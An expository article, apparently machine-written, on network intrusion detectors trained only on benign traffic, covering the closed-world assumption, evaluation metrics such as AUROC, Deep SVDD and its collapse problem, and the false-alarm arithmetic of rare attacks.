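# Anomaly Detectors Trained Only on Benign Data, and the Closed-World Assumption

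## What benign-only detection is, and two meanings of the closed-world assumption

Anomaly detection is the search for data that depart from an expected pattern. In computer security, programs use it to find attacks by monitoring network traffic or computer logs and raising an alarm when something looks unusual. A benign-only detector uses a model fitted only to recorded normal, or benign, activity and flags whatever lies too far from that model. It needs no examples of attacks, which is useful because labelling attacks takes experts' time and attackers keep inventing new kinds (network papers call these zero-day attacks). The drawback is false alarms, since much unusual activity is harmless.

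The method has no settled name. Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues (2022), in *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection*, call it semi-supervised because someone has to vouch that the training data are clean. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) describes a detector that learns only from benign system logs and calls the training unsupervised. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prefer "novelty detection" when the training data are clean and "anomaly detection" when they may contain a few abnormal samples, though they concede that most authors use the terms interchangeably.

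### From a network flow to an alarm

Network detectors usually work on flows. A flow is the series of packets in one connection that have the same source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol. For each flow, software computes summary numbers called features, such as the average packet length, the bytes sent per second or the longest gap between packets. Software can compute these without reading the packets' contents, so they remain available when the traffic is encrypted.

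*IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses an HTTPS flow, an encrypted visit to a website, as an illustration. The flow's packets average 512 bytes, and 14 of them travel in the forward direction. Together with the flow's other features, these numbers form a vector $x$. In the detectors most relevant here, a trained neural network, the encoder $\phi$, turns $x$ into a second vector $z = \phi(x)$, the embedding. Training places the embeddings of benign flows close together. The distance from $z$ to the mean of the benign embeddings, the centroid $\mu$, can then serve as an anomaly score $s(x)$, which grows as a flow looks less like the benign training data. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold $t$.

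"Distance" can mean more than one thing. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line kind,

$$\|z-\mu\| = \sqrt{\sum_j (z_j-\mu_j)^2}.$$

Cosine distance depends only on direction. The encoder scales every embedding to length 1, which places it on the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and the dot product $z\cdot\mu=\sum_j z_j\mu_j$ then equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

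$$d(z,\mu) = \frac{1 - z\cdot\mu}{2}.$$

Two vectors pointing the same way have distance 0, two at right angles have 0.5, and two pointing in opposite directions have 1. The mean of unit vectors is generally shorter than 1, so the centroid also needs rescaling to unit length: $\mu = \sum_i z_i \,/\, \|\sum_i z_i\|$, summing over the benign training flows.

Suppose an encoder has only two outputs and the benign centroid is at $(1, 0)$. The HTTPS flow maps to $(0.96, 0.28)$, so its score is $(1-0.96)/2 = 0.02$. A flow from a flood of bogus connection requests maps to $(-0.6, 0.8)$, so its score is $(1+0.6)/2 = 0.80$. With the threshold at 0.40, the HTTPS flow passes and the flood flow raises an alarm.

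On the unit sphere, the two distances give the same ranking because $\|z-\mu\|^2 = 2 - 2\,z\cdot\mu = 4\,d(z,\mu)$. Off the sphere, the choice between them can matter a good deal. The points $(1,0)$ and $(10,0)$ are 9 apart in Euclidean distance and 0 apart in cosine distance, so a cosine score discards any information in the embedding's length.

### Signatures, classifiers and Denning's premise

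Most working intrusion detection systems began with signatures, patterns that people write by hand for attacks they already know. Snort, an open-source tool, searches packets for such patterns. Rimmer and colleagues give the example of a web request that contains "etc/passwd", the file that lists user accounts on a Linux server. Signatures are fast and an analyst can read them, but they miss any attack for which nobody has written a rule.

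A classifier learns from labelled examples of benign traffic and attacks. Training pushes its output, an estimated probability of attack, towards 0 for benign flows and towards 1 for attacks. The trained classifier usually detects variants of the attacks in its training data. But training places the decision boundary where it best separates those particular attacks from benign traffic, so a new kind of attack could fall on either side.

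A benign-only detector draws its boundary around benign data instead. Fu and colleagues define the task as using a training set of benign flows, each a vector $x \in [0,1]^n$, to find a function $f:[0,1]^n \to \{0,1\}$ that returns 1 for attacks, including unseen ones. Their system encloses benign traffic in boxes rather than computing a score. The HTTPS flow above yields a box that admits mean packet lengths from 430 to 610 bytes and 9 to 22 forward packets, and a flow outside every box raises an alarm. After training on one day of benign traffic from the public benchmark CIC-IDS2017, the system reached an F1 score of 97.55% on a week of attacks. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) The two strongest classifiers in the comparison, trained on two days of data, reached 78.57% and 63.29%. Learning from benign data is not enough to guarantee such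 scores, however. Across six datasets, the best competing benign-only detector fell short of a perfect F1 by 5.7 to 47 times as much as Fu and colleagues' system did.

Benign-only detection relies on an idea from the computer scientist Dorothy Denning. Her paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) proposed that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally, so abnormal use could reveal an intruder. Someone guessing passwords, for instance, produces an unusual number of failed logins. Denning's model kept a statistical profile of each user's habits and compared new activity with it.

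Denning's premise is that attacks are unusual. Treating an alarm as a sign of attack also requires the converse, that unusual activity is an attack. A detector misses attacks when the premise fails and raises false alarms when the converse fails. Rimmer and colleagues list both among the conditions that anomaly detection needs. They also list a well-defined region that contains all normal traffic, training data free of attacks, and attacks that are all equally easy to detect, and they doubt every one of these conditions. Their evidence on Denning's premise includes a study by Iglesias and colleagues, which found that attacks lie farther from the bulk of traffic on average, but that the distributions of attack and normal traffic overlap strongly.

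### Recall, false positives and AUROC

How far a premise of this sort holds is a matter of measurement. Ten invented flows, in order of score, are enough to show the usual measures:

| Score | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | benign | benign | benign | attack | benign | attack | benign | attack | attack | attack |

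With the threshold at 0.40, four of the five attacks and one of the five benign flows raise an alarm. Recall, the share of attacks that raise an alarm, is 80%. The false positive rate, the share of benign inputs that raise one, is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 catches every attack but doubles the false positive rate to 40%.

Both numbers depend on the threshold, which researchers often leave for the user to set. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input. The five attacks and five benign flows in the table form 25 pairs. The attack at 0.20 scores higher than three benign flows, the attack at 0.50 scores higher than four, and the other three attacks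 score higher than all five. The attack therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88, on a scale where chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of attacks. Here, catching four of the five attacks gives only 80%, so the threshold has to drop below 0.20 to catch the lowest-scoring one, and FPR@95 is 40%.

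A detector can have a high AUROC and still have an unacceptably high false positive rate. In *Bridging the Closed-World Gap*, Pentapalli, Riep and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on BETH, a dataset of operating-system events from honeypots (decoys that attract attackers). The detector combined a classifier trained on suspicious insider activity with a distance score fitted to benign events. Its AUROC was 0.995, and it caught 157,329 of 158,432 events from a botnet attack absent from the training data, a recall of 99.3%. However, it also flagged 4,673 of 30,535 benign events, or 15.3%.

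Pentapalli and colleagues argue that a slightly different threshold would cut the false alarms drastically with little loss of recall. The reported AUROC of 0.9951 partly supports this. At every false positive rate below FPR@95, the detector misses more than 5% of attacks, so the area above the ROC curve, 1 − AUROC, must be at least 0.05 × FPR@95. That area is 0.0049, so FPR@95 is at most 9.8%. This is an improvement on 15.3%, and the true value may be much lower, but the AUROC alone does not guarantee a usable detector.

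By the same measure, Denning's premise seems to hold for noisy attacks but to weaken when an intruder behaves like an ordinary user. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) compared logons with a baseline of behaviour and inserted artificial attacks into the data. The AUROCs were 0.97 to 0.99 for password guessing, reconnaissance and misconfiguration, but only 0.70 for misuse of credentials and 0.64 for slow, patient access, which is not far above chance. Even the noisy attacks often went unreported, because the detector was limited to ten alerts a day, while an average of 25 attacks were inserted daily. It flagged 19% of the password guessing and 1% of the two quiet categories.

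### Two closed worlds

Some papers use the term "closed-world assumption" for the idea that unusual activity is hostile, which is the converse of Denning's premise. Others use it for something that benign-only detectors are supposed to avoid.

The term "closed-world assumption" comes from databases. *Closed World Assumption*, a teaching page from UT Austin, explains that if a database contains all the relevant facts, anything one cannot prove from it counts as false. For example, if a company's records show no employee over 80, the company presumably has none.

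Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson brought the term "closed-world assumption" into intrusion detection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a critique of machine learning in that field. They quote a data-mining textbook by Witten and colleagues, who describe giving only positive examples and "adopting a standing assumption that the rest are negative". Witten and colleagues thought this had little practical use, because in real problems one can rarely be certain that the examples cover every case. A benign-only detector does the same thing, with benign behaviour as the positive class and attacks as "the rest".

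In symbols, let $B$ be the set of benign inputs that will occur in use, and let $\hat B = \{x : s(x) \le t\}$ be the region that the detector accepts after training. The assumption is

$$B \subseteq \hat B, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad x \notin \hat B \;\Rightarrow\; x \text{ is an attack}.$$

We use *closed world of benign data* to mean the assumption that the training data cover all benign behaviour and that anything unfamiliar is hostile. When this assumption fails, the detector raises a false alarm.

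The closed-world assumption can fail badly. The detector in *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* scores log entries by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts them. On one split of the dataset, its AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning that a random benign entry was more likely than not to look more anomalous than a random attack entry. The researchers attributed this to a large volume of benign patterns that appeared only in that split, and they saw something similar in a rival detector. Fu and colleagues' F1 rose from 97.55% to 99.65% as they added more days of training data, which suggests a milder dependence on how much benign traffic the training data covers. Unfamiliar benign traffic may have caused some of the earlier errors, but F1 combines false alarms with missed attacks, so it cannot confirm this.

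Research on image recognition uses the term differently. In *Beyond the closed-world assumption*, Denzler, Rodner and colleagues apply it to classifiers that assign each image to the most plausible of a fixed set of known classes. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs, for example, will label a photograph of a zebra as one or the other. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, call this "closed set" recognition, as opposed to open-set recognition, where unknown classes can appear in use. In *Towards Open Set*, Bendale (2016) describes most recognition systems as designed for "a static closed world" and points out that nobody can train on every possible unknown object.

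Several intrusion-detection papers follow this usage. Rimmer and colleagues regard attack classifiers as closed-world and anomaly detectors as "inherently open-world". Pentapalli and colleagues attach the closed-world assumption to supervised models and list false alarms as a separate problem with unsupervised ones. Wilkie and colleagues say that their method, CLAD, which trains on known attacks as well as benign traffic, relaxes the assumption much as anomaly detectors do.

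Their notation makes the assumption precise. Let $\mathcal{Y} = \{0, 1, \dots, N_c\}$ be the classes in the training data, with 0 for benign and the rest for known kinds of attack, and let $y' = 0$ for benign and $y' = 1$ for any attack. A classifier learns $P(y' \mid x,\, y \in \mathcal{Y})$, the probability of attack given that the flow belongs to a known class. Its user needs $P(y' \mid x)$, without that condition. Treating them as the same,

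$$P(y' \mid x,\, y \in \mathcal{Y}) = P(y' \mid x),$$

is safe if every attack met in use belongs to a class seen in training. This is the *closed world of attacks*. Far from all the training data, the left-hand side has no evidence behind it, yet the network still returns a number, and that number may be close to 0. The result is then a missed attack.

In the logon study, for example, a second-stage classifier sorted flagged activity into kinds of attack and could reject whatever matched none of them. When given attack categories absent from its training, it correctly rejected 92.5% of the reconnaissance, but it labelled 60% of the password guessing and 83% of the slow access as expected behaviour. A working system would dismiss activity labelled that way.

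So the same term can be used to criticize benign-only detectors or to support them. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) cites Sommer and Paxson for the view that the closed-world assumption is the central failure of anomaly-based detectors, while Rimmer and colleagues present anomaly detection as the way out of a closed world. These statements are compatible because they concern different gaps in the training data. Salehi and colleagues' account of open-set recognition helps explain the difference. A model trains on $K$ classes and then meets $N$, of which $N-K$ are new. A conventional classifier assumes that $K = N$. One-class classification is the extreme case $K = 1$, which is the most open by this count, but counting classes doesn't show whether the examples of the one known class are complete.

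Wilkie and colleagues' formula for what anomaly detectors do has the same blind spot. They write it as $P(x \mid y'=0,\, y\in\mathcal{Y}) = P(x \mid y'=0)$: the distribution of benign traffic is the same whether or not one restricts attention to known classes. This is true by definition, since benign traffic always carries the label 0 and 0 always belongs to $\mathcal{Y}$. A detector needs something stronger, namely

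$$P_{\text{train}}(x \mid y=0) \approx P_{\text{use}}(x \mid y=0),$$

that benign traffic in use resembles the benign traffic in the training data. No choice of attack classes can secure that. An office that installs new backup software changes the right-hand side overnight, and a detector that makes no assumption at all about attacks will still raise the alarm.

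## Deep SVDD: mapping normal data close to one point

The score in the HTTPS example depends on an encoder that already maps benign flows close to one point. Deep Support Vector Data Description (Deep SVDD) is a widely used way to train such an encoder on benign data alone. Training moves every benign embedding towards a fixed centre, and the anomaly score is the distance from that centre. The method is based on two older ones that draw a boundary around normal data without training an encoder.

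### Enclosing normal data in a sphere

Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, fitted a spherical boundary around a dataset. Support vector data description (SVDD) applies a fixed function $\psi$ to each training input and looks for the smallest sphere, with centre $c$ and radius $R$, that contains most of the results:

$$\min_{R,\,c,\,\xi}\; R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\psi(x_i)-c\|^2 \le R^2+\xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

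The slack $\xi_i$ is the amount by which a point's squared distance from the centre exceeds $R^2$. Without slack, the sphere would have to contain every training point, so one odd recording could enlarge it. After training, any input outside the sphere counts as an anomaly.

The parameter $\nu$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on slack in the objective. With 1,000 training points and $\nu = 0.05$, each unit of slack has weight 1/50. Raising $R^2$ by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts a fiftieth of it for every point outside the sphere. Enlarging the sphere therefore lowers the objective while more than 50 points lie outside, and shrinking it lowers the objective while fewer do. The best sphere leaves at most 5% of the training data outside, so $\nu$ caps the false positive rate on that data. The cap carries over to new traffic only if that traffic resembles the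 training data, which is the closed-world assumption applied to benign data.

A plain sphere fits most data badly, so $\psi$ usually maps inputs into a space with many more dimensions, where a sphere can correspond to a curved boundary around the original data. The centre may then have too many coordinates to handle directly. Chang, Lee and Lin explain that Tax and Duin solved an equivalent problem that needs only the dot products $\psi(x_i)\cdot\psi(x_j)$, and a formula called a kernel gives these.

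*Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues, 2001) presents the one-class support vector machine (SVM), which uses a plane instead of a sphere. The plane separates the mapped data from the origin and lies as far from the origin as possible, again with some slack. The two methods are equivalent with the popular Gaussian kernel, because it gives every mapped point length 1. The points then lie on a unit sphere, where a second sphere can cut off the same cap as a plane.

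Both methods scale badly because they compare every pair of training points, which takes 40 billion dot products for 200,000 flows. The kernel is also fixed in advance, so the result depends heavily on how well people chose the input features.

### Training the encoder

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, replaced the fixed function $\psi$ with a neural network $\phi$ and trained it to make the sphere small. The procedure has four steps:

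1. Train an autoencoder on benign data. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses the input and a decoder that reconstructs the input from the compressed version. Discard the decoder and keep the encoder as $\phi$.
2. Pass the benign training data through $\phi$ once and take the mean of the embeddings as the centre $c$. From here on, $c$ stays fixed.
3. Adjust the network's weights $W$ to minimise the mean squared distance from $c$, plus a small penalty on large weights:

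$$\min_{W}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi(x_i;W)-c\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\|W^{\ell}\|_F^2.$$

4. Score a new input by its squared distance, $s(x)=\|\phi(x;W)-c\|^2$.

To map varied benign inputs close to one point, the network has to discard their differences and keep what they have in common. Ideally, an attack lacks those common properties, so the network maps it farther away.

Ruff and colleagues also proposed a soft-boundary version, which keeps the radius and the slack of the older method. With $s(x_i)$ for a training point's squared distance from the centre, as in step 4, the objective is

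$$\min_{W,\,R}\;\Big[R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i}\max\big(s(x_i)-R^2,\;0\big)\Big] + \text{the same penalty on large weights}.$$

Here only points outside the sphere affect the weight updates. Training alternates between updating the weights for a few passes through the data with $R$ fixed and finding the best $R$ for those weights. The parameter $\nu$ again limits the share of training points outside the sphere.

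Ruff and colleagues tested both versions on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). In each trial, one of the ten classes was normal and the other nine were anomalies. On MNIST, the simpler version had a mean AUROC of 0.948, against 0.913 for the one-class SVM. On CIFAR-10, both methods averaged 0.648, and with birds as the normal class, Deep SVDD scored 0.508, barely above chance. The one-class SVM had a small advantage because Ruff and colleagues tuned its kernel on labelled test images. The older methods did best on classes whose images share an overall layout, such as trucks, where most photographs divide into street and sky.

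The soft boundary should help when some attacks have slipped into the training data, because the sphere can leave them outside. Kamiguchi and Nishio (2026), in *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation*, tested this version on three sets of network flows, first with clean training data and then with about 10% attack flows mixed in. The best achievable F1 fell from 0.973 to 0.925 on one dataset, from 0.831 to 0.797 on another, and from 0.876 to 0.590 on the third. However, they set $\nu$ to 0.975, which allows nearly all the training data to lie outside the sphere and makes the loss almost the same as the simpler one. The experiment therefore shows how much contamination can hurt Deep SVDD, but gives little evidence about whether a $\nu$ matched to the contamination would have helped. Their own solution trains copies of the model at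 separate network gateways and leaves out those that drift far from the shared model. This brought F1 on the third dataset back up to 0.823.

### Hypersphere collapse

The loss does not require the network to place any input far from the centre. A network that outputs $c$ for every input has a mean squared distance of zero, the lowest possible, but it gives every input the same score and has learned nothing about benign traffic. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and proved that three ordinary design choices allow it.

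A network with one input and one output shows why. Let $x$ be a flow's mean packet length as a multiple of the usual length, with benign values between 0.9 and 1.1. The network outputs $wx$, and the centre is 1. Benign outputs are closest to the centre when $w$ is close to 1. The distance is then small for most benign flows and large for a flow with $x=3$.

With a bias term, a constant that the network can learn to add, the output becomes $wx+b$. Setting $w=0$ and $b=1$ gives an output of 1 for every flow, and the loss is zero. If training can also move the centre, setting $w=0$ and $c=0$ gives zero loss without a bias.

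Bounded activations create a bias indirectly. An activation is the function that a network unit applies to its weighted input, and tanh, for example, never exceeds 1. A unit that computes $\tanh(10x)$ returns almost exactly 1 for every $x$ above 0.9. The next layer can multiply this constant by any weight, which has the same effect as a bias term.

Ruff and colleagues therefore fix the centre away from the output of an all-zero network, remove every bias term, and use activations with no upper limit. Without biases, the network is less able to shift its activations to useful ranges. In *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) proposed two alternatives that each add a term to the loss and let the network keep its biases.

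One method adds a temporary output layer and trains it to predict random yes-or-no labels, drawn afresh for every input at every step. This is meant to make the network keep inputs apart, since it has to do so to label them differently. But random labels are unpredictable, so the best possible average loss is $\ln 2$, achieved by giving each answer a probability of one half. A collapsed network, which maps every input to the same point, can do that too. The added loss term therefore doesn't make collapse a worse solution, and any protection has to come from the disturbance that the random labels cause during training.

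The other term penalises a lack of variety directly. With $v$ for the variance of the embeddings in a small batch of inputs, averaged over their dimensions, it is

$$\max\{0,\; d-v\}.$$

A collapsed network has $v=0$ and incurs the full penalty $d$. Chong and colleagues found in preliminary tests that a constant $d$ could prevent collapse but severely hinder learning. They instead started $d$ at 0.1 and divided it by ten every three passes through the data, so the threshold is only 0.0001 after nine passes.

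They also adjusted the weight of the extra term during training, in proportion to the ratio of the distance loss to the extra term. This stops the distance loss from dominating early on, but the weight shrinks towards zero as the distance loss does, so the term protects less against collapse as the network approaches it.

The results were mixed. On CIFAR-10, where the anomalies were photographs with random strokes drawn across them, the random-label term raised the AUROC from 0.857 to 0.913. The variance term raised it from 0.702 to 0.808 on a second image collection but lowered it from 0.840 to 0.785 on a third. Networks with biases and no extra term often did about as well as networks without biases, which suggests that a bias allows collapse but doesn't make it likely. The size of the training steps mattered more. With steps ten or a hundred times the usual size, the standard method and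 both alternatives collapsed. Chong and colleagues could still report usable scores because they kept the best version of each network from before the collapse. They chose it using validation images that included anomalies, which a developer with only benign data wouldn't have.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, still list collapse as one of Deep SVDD's three main weaknesses, along with poor interpretability and a centre computed as an average before training. Other researchers have added a reconstruction loss or generated artificial anomalies close to the benign data. Yang and colleagues use a few labelled anomalies, so their detector is not trained only on benign data.

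### Links to likelihood and entropy

A different kind of network rules out collapse altogether. A normalizing flow (no relation to network flows) is an invertible neural network that turns complicated data into a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian. Invertibility means that two different inputs can never have the same output. It also makes it possible to calculate the probability density that the model assigns to an input:

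$$p(x) = p_B(\phi(x))\,|\det J(x)|.$$

Here $p_B$ is the density of the simple distribution, and $|\det J(x)|$ measures how much the network stretches volume around $x$.

Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, studied flows that stretch volume by the same factor $D$ everywhere. They chose a Gaussian centred on $c$ with variance 1/2 in each dimension, whose density is proportional to $\exp(-\|z-c\|^2)$. Taking logarithms gives

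$$-\ln p(x) = \|\phi(x)-c\|^2 - \ln D + \text{constant}.$$

Maximum-likelihood training minimises the average of the left-hand side over the training data. It therefore minimises the Deep SVDD distance loss with $-\ln D$ in place of the penalty on large weights.

The extra term prevents collapse. Suppose the embeddings have $d$ dimensions and a mean squared distance $V$ from the centre. Scaling all their distances from the centre by a factor $a$ changes the distance loss to $a^2V$ and adds $-d\ln a$ to the extra term, which grows without limit as $a$ approaches 0. The total loss is lowest when $a^2 = d/(2V)$, which makes the mean squared distance $d/2$ whatever the value of $V$.

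A constant stretching factor has a second benefit, which is that inputs with a lower estimated density always land farther from the centre. Deep SVDD offers no such guarantee. Abu Zaid and colleagues proved this with benign data that follow a standard Gaussian in $d>2$ dimensions, so that inputs near the origin are the most typical. Their map places each input $x$ at a distance of $1/(\alpha\|x\|)$ from the centre. The mean squared distance is then

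$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2(d-2)},$$

which is 0.00125 for $d=10$ and $\alpha=10$ and approaches zero as $\alpha$ grows. Yet the ranking is exactly backwards, with the strangest inputs closest to the centre. The proof shows that a low loss is compatible with a useless score, though not that training would produce one. In experiments on artificial data with 2 to 128 dimensions, Deep SVDD's distances did not follow the true density, while those of the uniformly scaling flow did throughout.

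Abu Zaid and colleagues put uniformly scaling flows into three existing detectors of manufacturing defects, and the clearest gains were in stability. On one benchmark, results varied less from run to run for all three detectors, while the mean AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.908 for one, rose from 0.927 to 0.945 for another, and barely changed for the third. These tests compare one kind of flow with another, so they do not measure the advantage over Deep SVDD.

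The distance loss also has an interpretation in terms of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, considered embeddings that follow a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. Its entropy is

$$H = \frac{d}{2}\left(1+\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)\right).$$

If the Gaussian is centred on $c$, the mean squared distance to $c$ is $d\sigma^2$, so reducing the distance loss reduces the entropy. If the embeddings have the same variance but are not Gaussian, the formula gives an upper limit on their entropy, because no distribution with that variance has more entropy than the Gaussian.

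On this interpretation, the two stages of Deep SVDD have opposite aims. Pre-training the autoencoder makes the embedding retain as much information about the input as possible, while the second stage concentrates the benign embeddings into a low-entropy distribution. Nothing in the second stage preserves the information retained in the first. Collapse is the limiting case, in which $\sigma^2$ reaches zero and the entropy falls without bound. The formula covers only benign embeddings. Deep SAD, the extension introduced in the same paper, adds a term for labelled anomalies.

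### A two-dimensional example

Even when an encoder doesn't collapse, it can discard the wrong information. Suppose each flow has two features. As before, $x_1$ is the mean packet length as a multiple of the usual length. The second, $x_2$, is the amount of data sent out of the network, in standard deviations above or below the average. The training data are four benign flows:

$$(0.9,\,-1),\quad (0.9,\,1),\quad (1.1,\,-1),\quad (1.1,\,1).$$

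Packet length is stable across the four points, but the amount of outgoing data varies a lot. The encoder has one weight for each feature and no biases, so $\phi(x)=(w_1x_1,\;w_2x_2)$. Because it has as many outputs as inputs, it can learn to copy the input during pre-training, which gives $w_1=w_2=1$. The centre is then the mean of the four points, $(1,0)$.

Training minimises the average of $(w_1x_1-1)^2+(w_2x_2)^2$. Since $x_2^2=1$ for all four flows, the second term equals $w_2^2$ and is smallest at $w_2=0$. The best $w_1$ is 0.99. The mean squared distance falls from 1.01 to 0.0099, which is a very good result as measured by the training objective.

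Two new flows arrive. One comes from a harmless video-call program that nobody in the office had used before. Its packets are 1.5 times the usual length, and its amount of outgoing data is average, $(1.5,\,0)$. The other comes from an intruder copying files out of the network in packets of the usual length, $(1,\,4)$. The table gives their squared distances from the centre, and the threshold is the highest score of any training flow. The last column is for a uniformly scaling flow with a linear map.

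| Input | Before training | After Deep SVDD | Uniformly scaling flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four benign training flows | 1.01 | 0.008 to 0.012 | 1 |
| New benign program | 0.25 | 0.235 | 12.5 |
| Data theft | 16 | 0.0001 | 8 |

The detector classifies both new flows correctly before training but misclassifies both afterward. The video call lands far outside the sphere and raises a false alarm, while the theft lands closer to the centre than any of the benign flows.

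Deep SVDD dropped the outgoing data because that feature varied most among benign flows, and it was the only feature in which the theft differed from benign traffic. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* describes the loss as making the network extract the factors "most stable within the dataset". Whether those factors also separate attacks from benign traffic depends on the attacks, and the training data contain no information about attacks. An attack that used unusually long packets, for example, would have stood out clearly.

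The uniformly scaling flow can't discard a feature, so it detects the theft. It still raises a false alarm on the video call, which it scores even higher than the theft. Modelling the training data more faithfully doesn't prevent false alarms on benign behaviour that is missing from that data.

### Intrusion detection on network graphs

TGN-SVDD, which applies Deep SVDD to real traffic, makes both kinds of error, though much less often than in the example. Liuliakov, Schulz and colleagues first presented it in 2023 and describe it in *One-Class Intrusion Detection with Dynamic Graphs* (2025). It treats a network as a graph in which each computer's address is a node and each flow is a timestamped link between two nodes. The encoder keeps a memory vector for every address and updates it after each flow, so a flow's embedding depends on what both computers did earlier. The score is the squared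 distance between this embedding and a centre. Liuliakov and colleagues train the centre together with the weights, which Ruff and colleagues had warned against, but the results show no sign of collapse.

They trained on 200,000 benign flows from Monday's traffic in CIC-IDS2017, the benchmark that Fu and colleagues used, and set the threshold so that 1% of those flows exceeded it. For each of the other weekdays, they tested on the rest of Monday's traffic followed by that day's traffic.

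| Test day | Benign flows flagged | Attack flows caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 1,920 of 295,133 (0.7%) | 6,954 of 6,954 | 0.999 |
| Wednesday | 1,764 of 303,552 (0.6%) | 23,650 of 23,650 | 0.999 |
| Thursday | 55,184 of 342,292 (16.1%) | 2,038 of 2,044 | 0.994 |
| Friday | 1,471 of 278,168 (0.5%) | 204,053 of 205,300 | 0.995 |

These AUROCs are far above the mean of 0.736 that Wilkie and colleagues measured for ordinary Deep SVDD on known attacks in another set of network flows. The graph seems to account for much of the success. When Liuliakov and colleagues removed all the flow features and kept only the record of which computers communicated and when, the AUROC stayed at 0.992 or higher.

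On Thursday, however, the false positive rate was 16 times what the threshold was meant to allow, and only one alarm in 28 was a real attack. Liuliakov and colleagues do not explain the jump. Thursday's traffic may have included benign behaviour that was absent on Monday. Labelling errors may also have raised the rate. They labelled attacks by the time and the addresses of attacker and victim, so hostile traffic that a compromised machine sent on to its neighbours could have been labelled benign.

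On Friday, the detector missed all 1,247 flows from a botnet, a group of machines under an attacker's control. The flows landed inside the sphere, like the theft in the example. Floods and port scans made up more than 99% of that day's attack flows, so the detector could miss a whole class of attack with hardly any effect on overall recall.

Liuliakov and colleagues also suspected a shortcut. Most attacks came from a single address that never appeared in the training data, so the detector might have been flagging the unfamiliar address. They copied 500 benign training flows, gave the copies the attacker's address, and trained again. On Friday's data, recall rose from 0.993 to 0.999. At that recall, the retrained detector missed about 300 attacks at most, so this small change to the benign data must have moved most of the botnet flows from inside the sphere to outside it.

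Harmless but unfamiliar events caused more trouble. In *Noise Robust One-Class Intrusion Detection on Dynamic Graphs*, Liuliakov, Schulz and colleagues (2025) added flows between randomly chosen computers to the test data and counted them as benign. With one random flow for every ten ordinary benign flows, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.83, depending on the day. With one for every two, it was between 0.56 and 0.61. At that second ratio, the AUROC would have been $0.99/1.5=0.66$ if every random flow had outscored every attack but attacks had still outscored 99% of ordinary benign flows. The measured values are lower, so the random flows probably also changed the scores of other traffic, perhaps by altering the computers' memory vectors.

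A revised version estimates how uncertain each embedding is and uses this to set noisy events aside. When tested with one random flow for every two ordinary ones, it had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88. But its training data included artificial flows between random pairs of computers, much like those in the test, so the result does not show how it would score a new benign program.

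## Why rare attacks and varied normal traffic produce false alarms

On most days, Liuliakov and colleagues' detector flagged only 0.5% to 0.7% of benign flows. Whether that rate is low enough depends on the share of flows that are attacks, which is very small in a working network.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

If a network carries 1,000,000 flows a day and 100 of them are attacks, a detector with 95% recall raises 95 correct alarms a day. The other 999,900 flows are benign, and the number of false alarms is their number times the false positive rate.

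| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Correct alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 199,980 | 95 | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,106 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 95 | 1.9%, or 1 in 54 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 95 | 90% |

The false-positive rate in the top row is slightly higher than the detector's rate on Thursday, when it flagged 16.1% of benign flows. The middle row matches the detector's best day, and even at that rate an analyst would have to open 54 alarms to find one attack.

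In general, if a share $\pi$ of all flows are attacks, $R$ is the recall and $F$ is the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Half the alarms are real when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which here requires $F \approx 0.0095\%$. The false positive rate therefore has to be about as small as the share of attacks in the traffic. Better recall hardly helps. In the middle row, perfect recall would raise the share of real alarms only from 1.9% to 2.0%.

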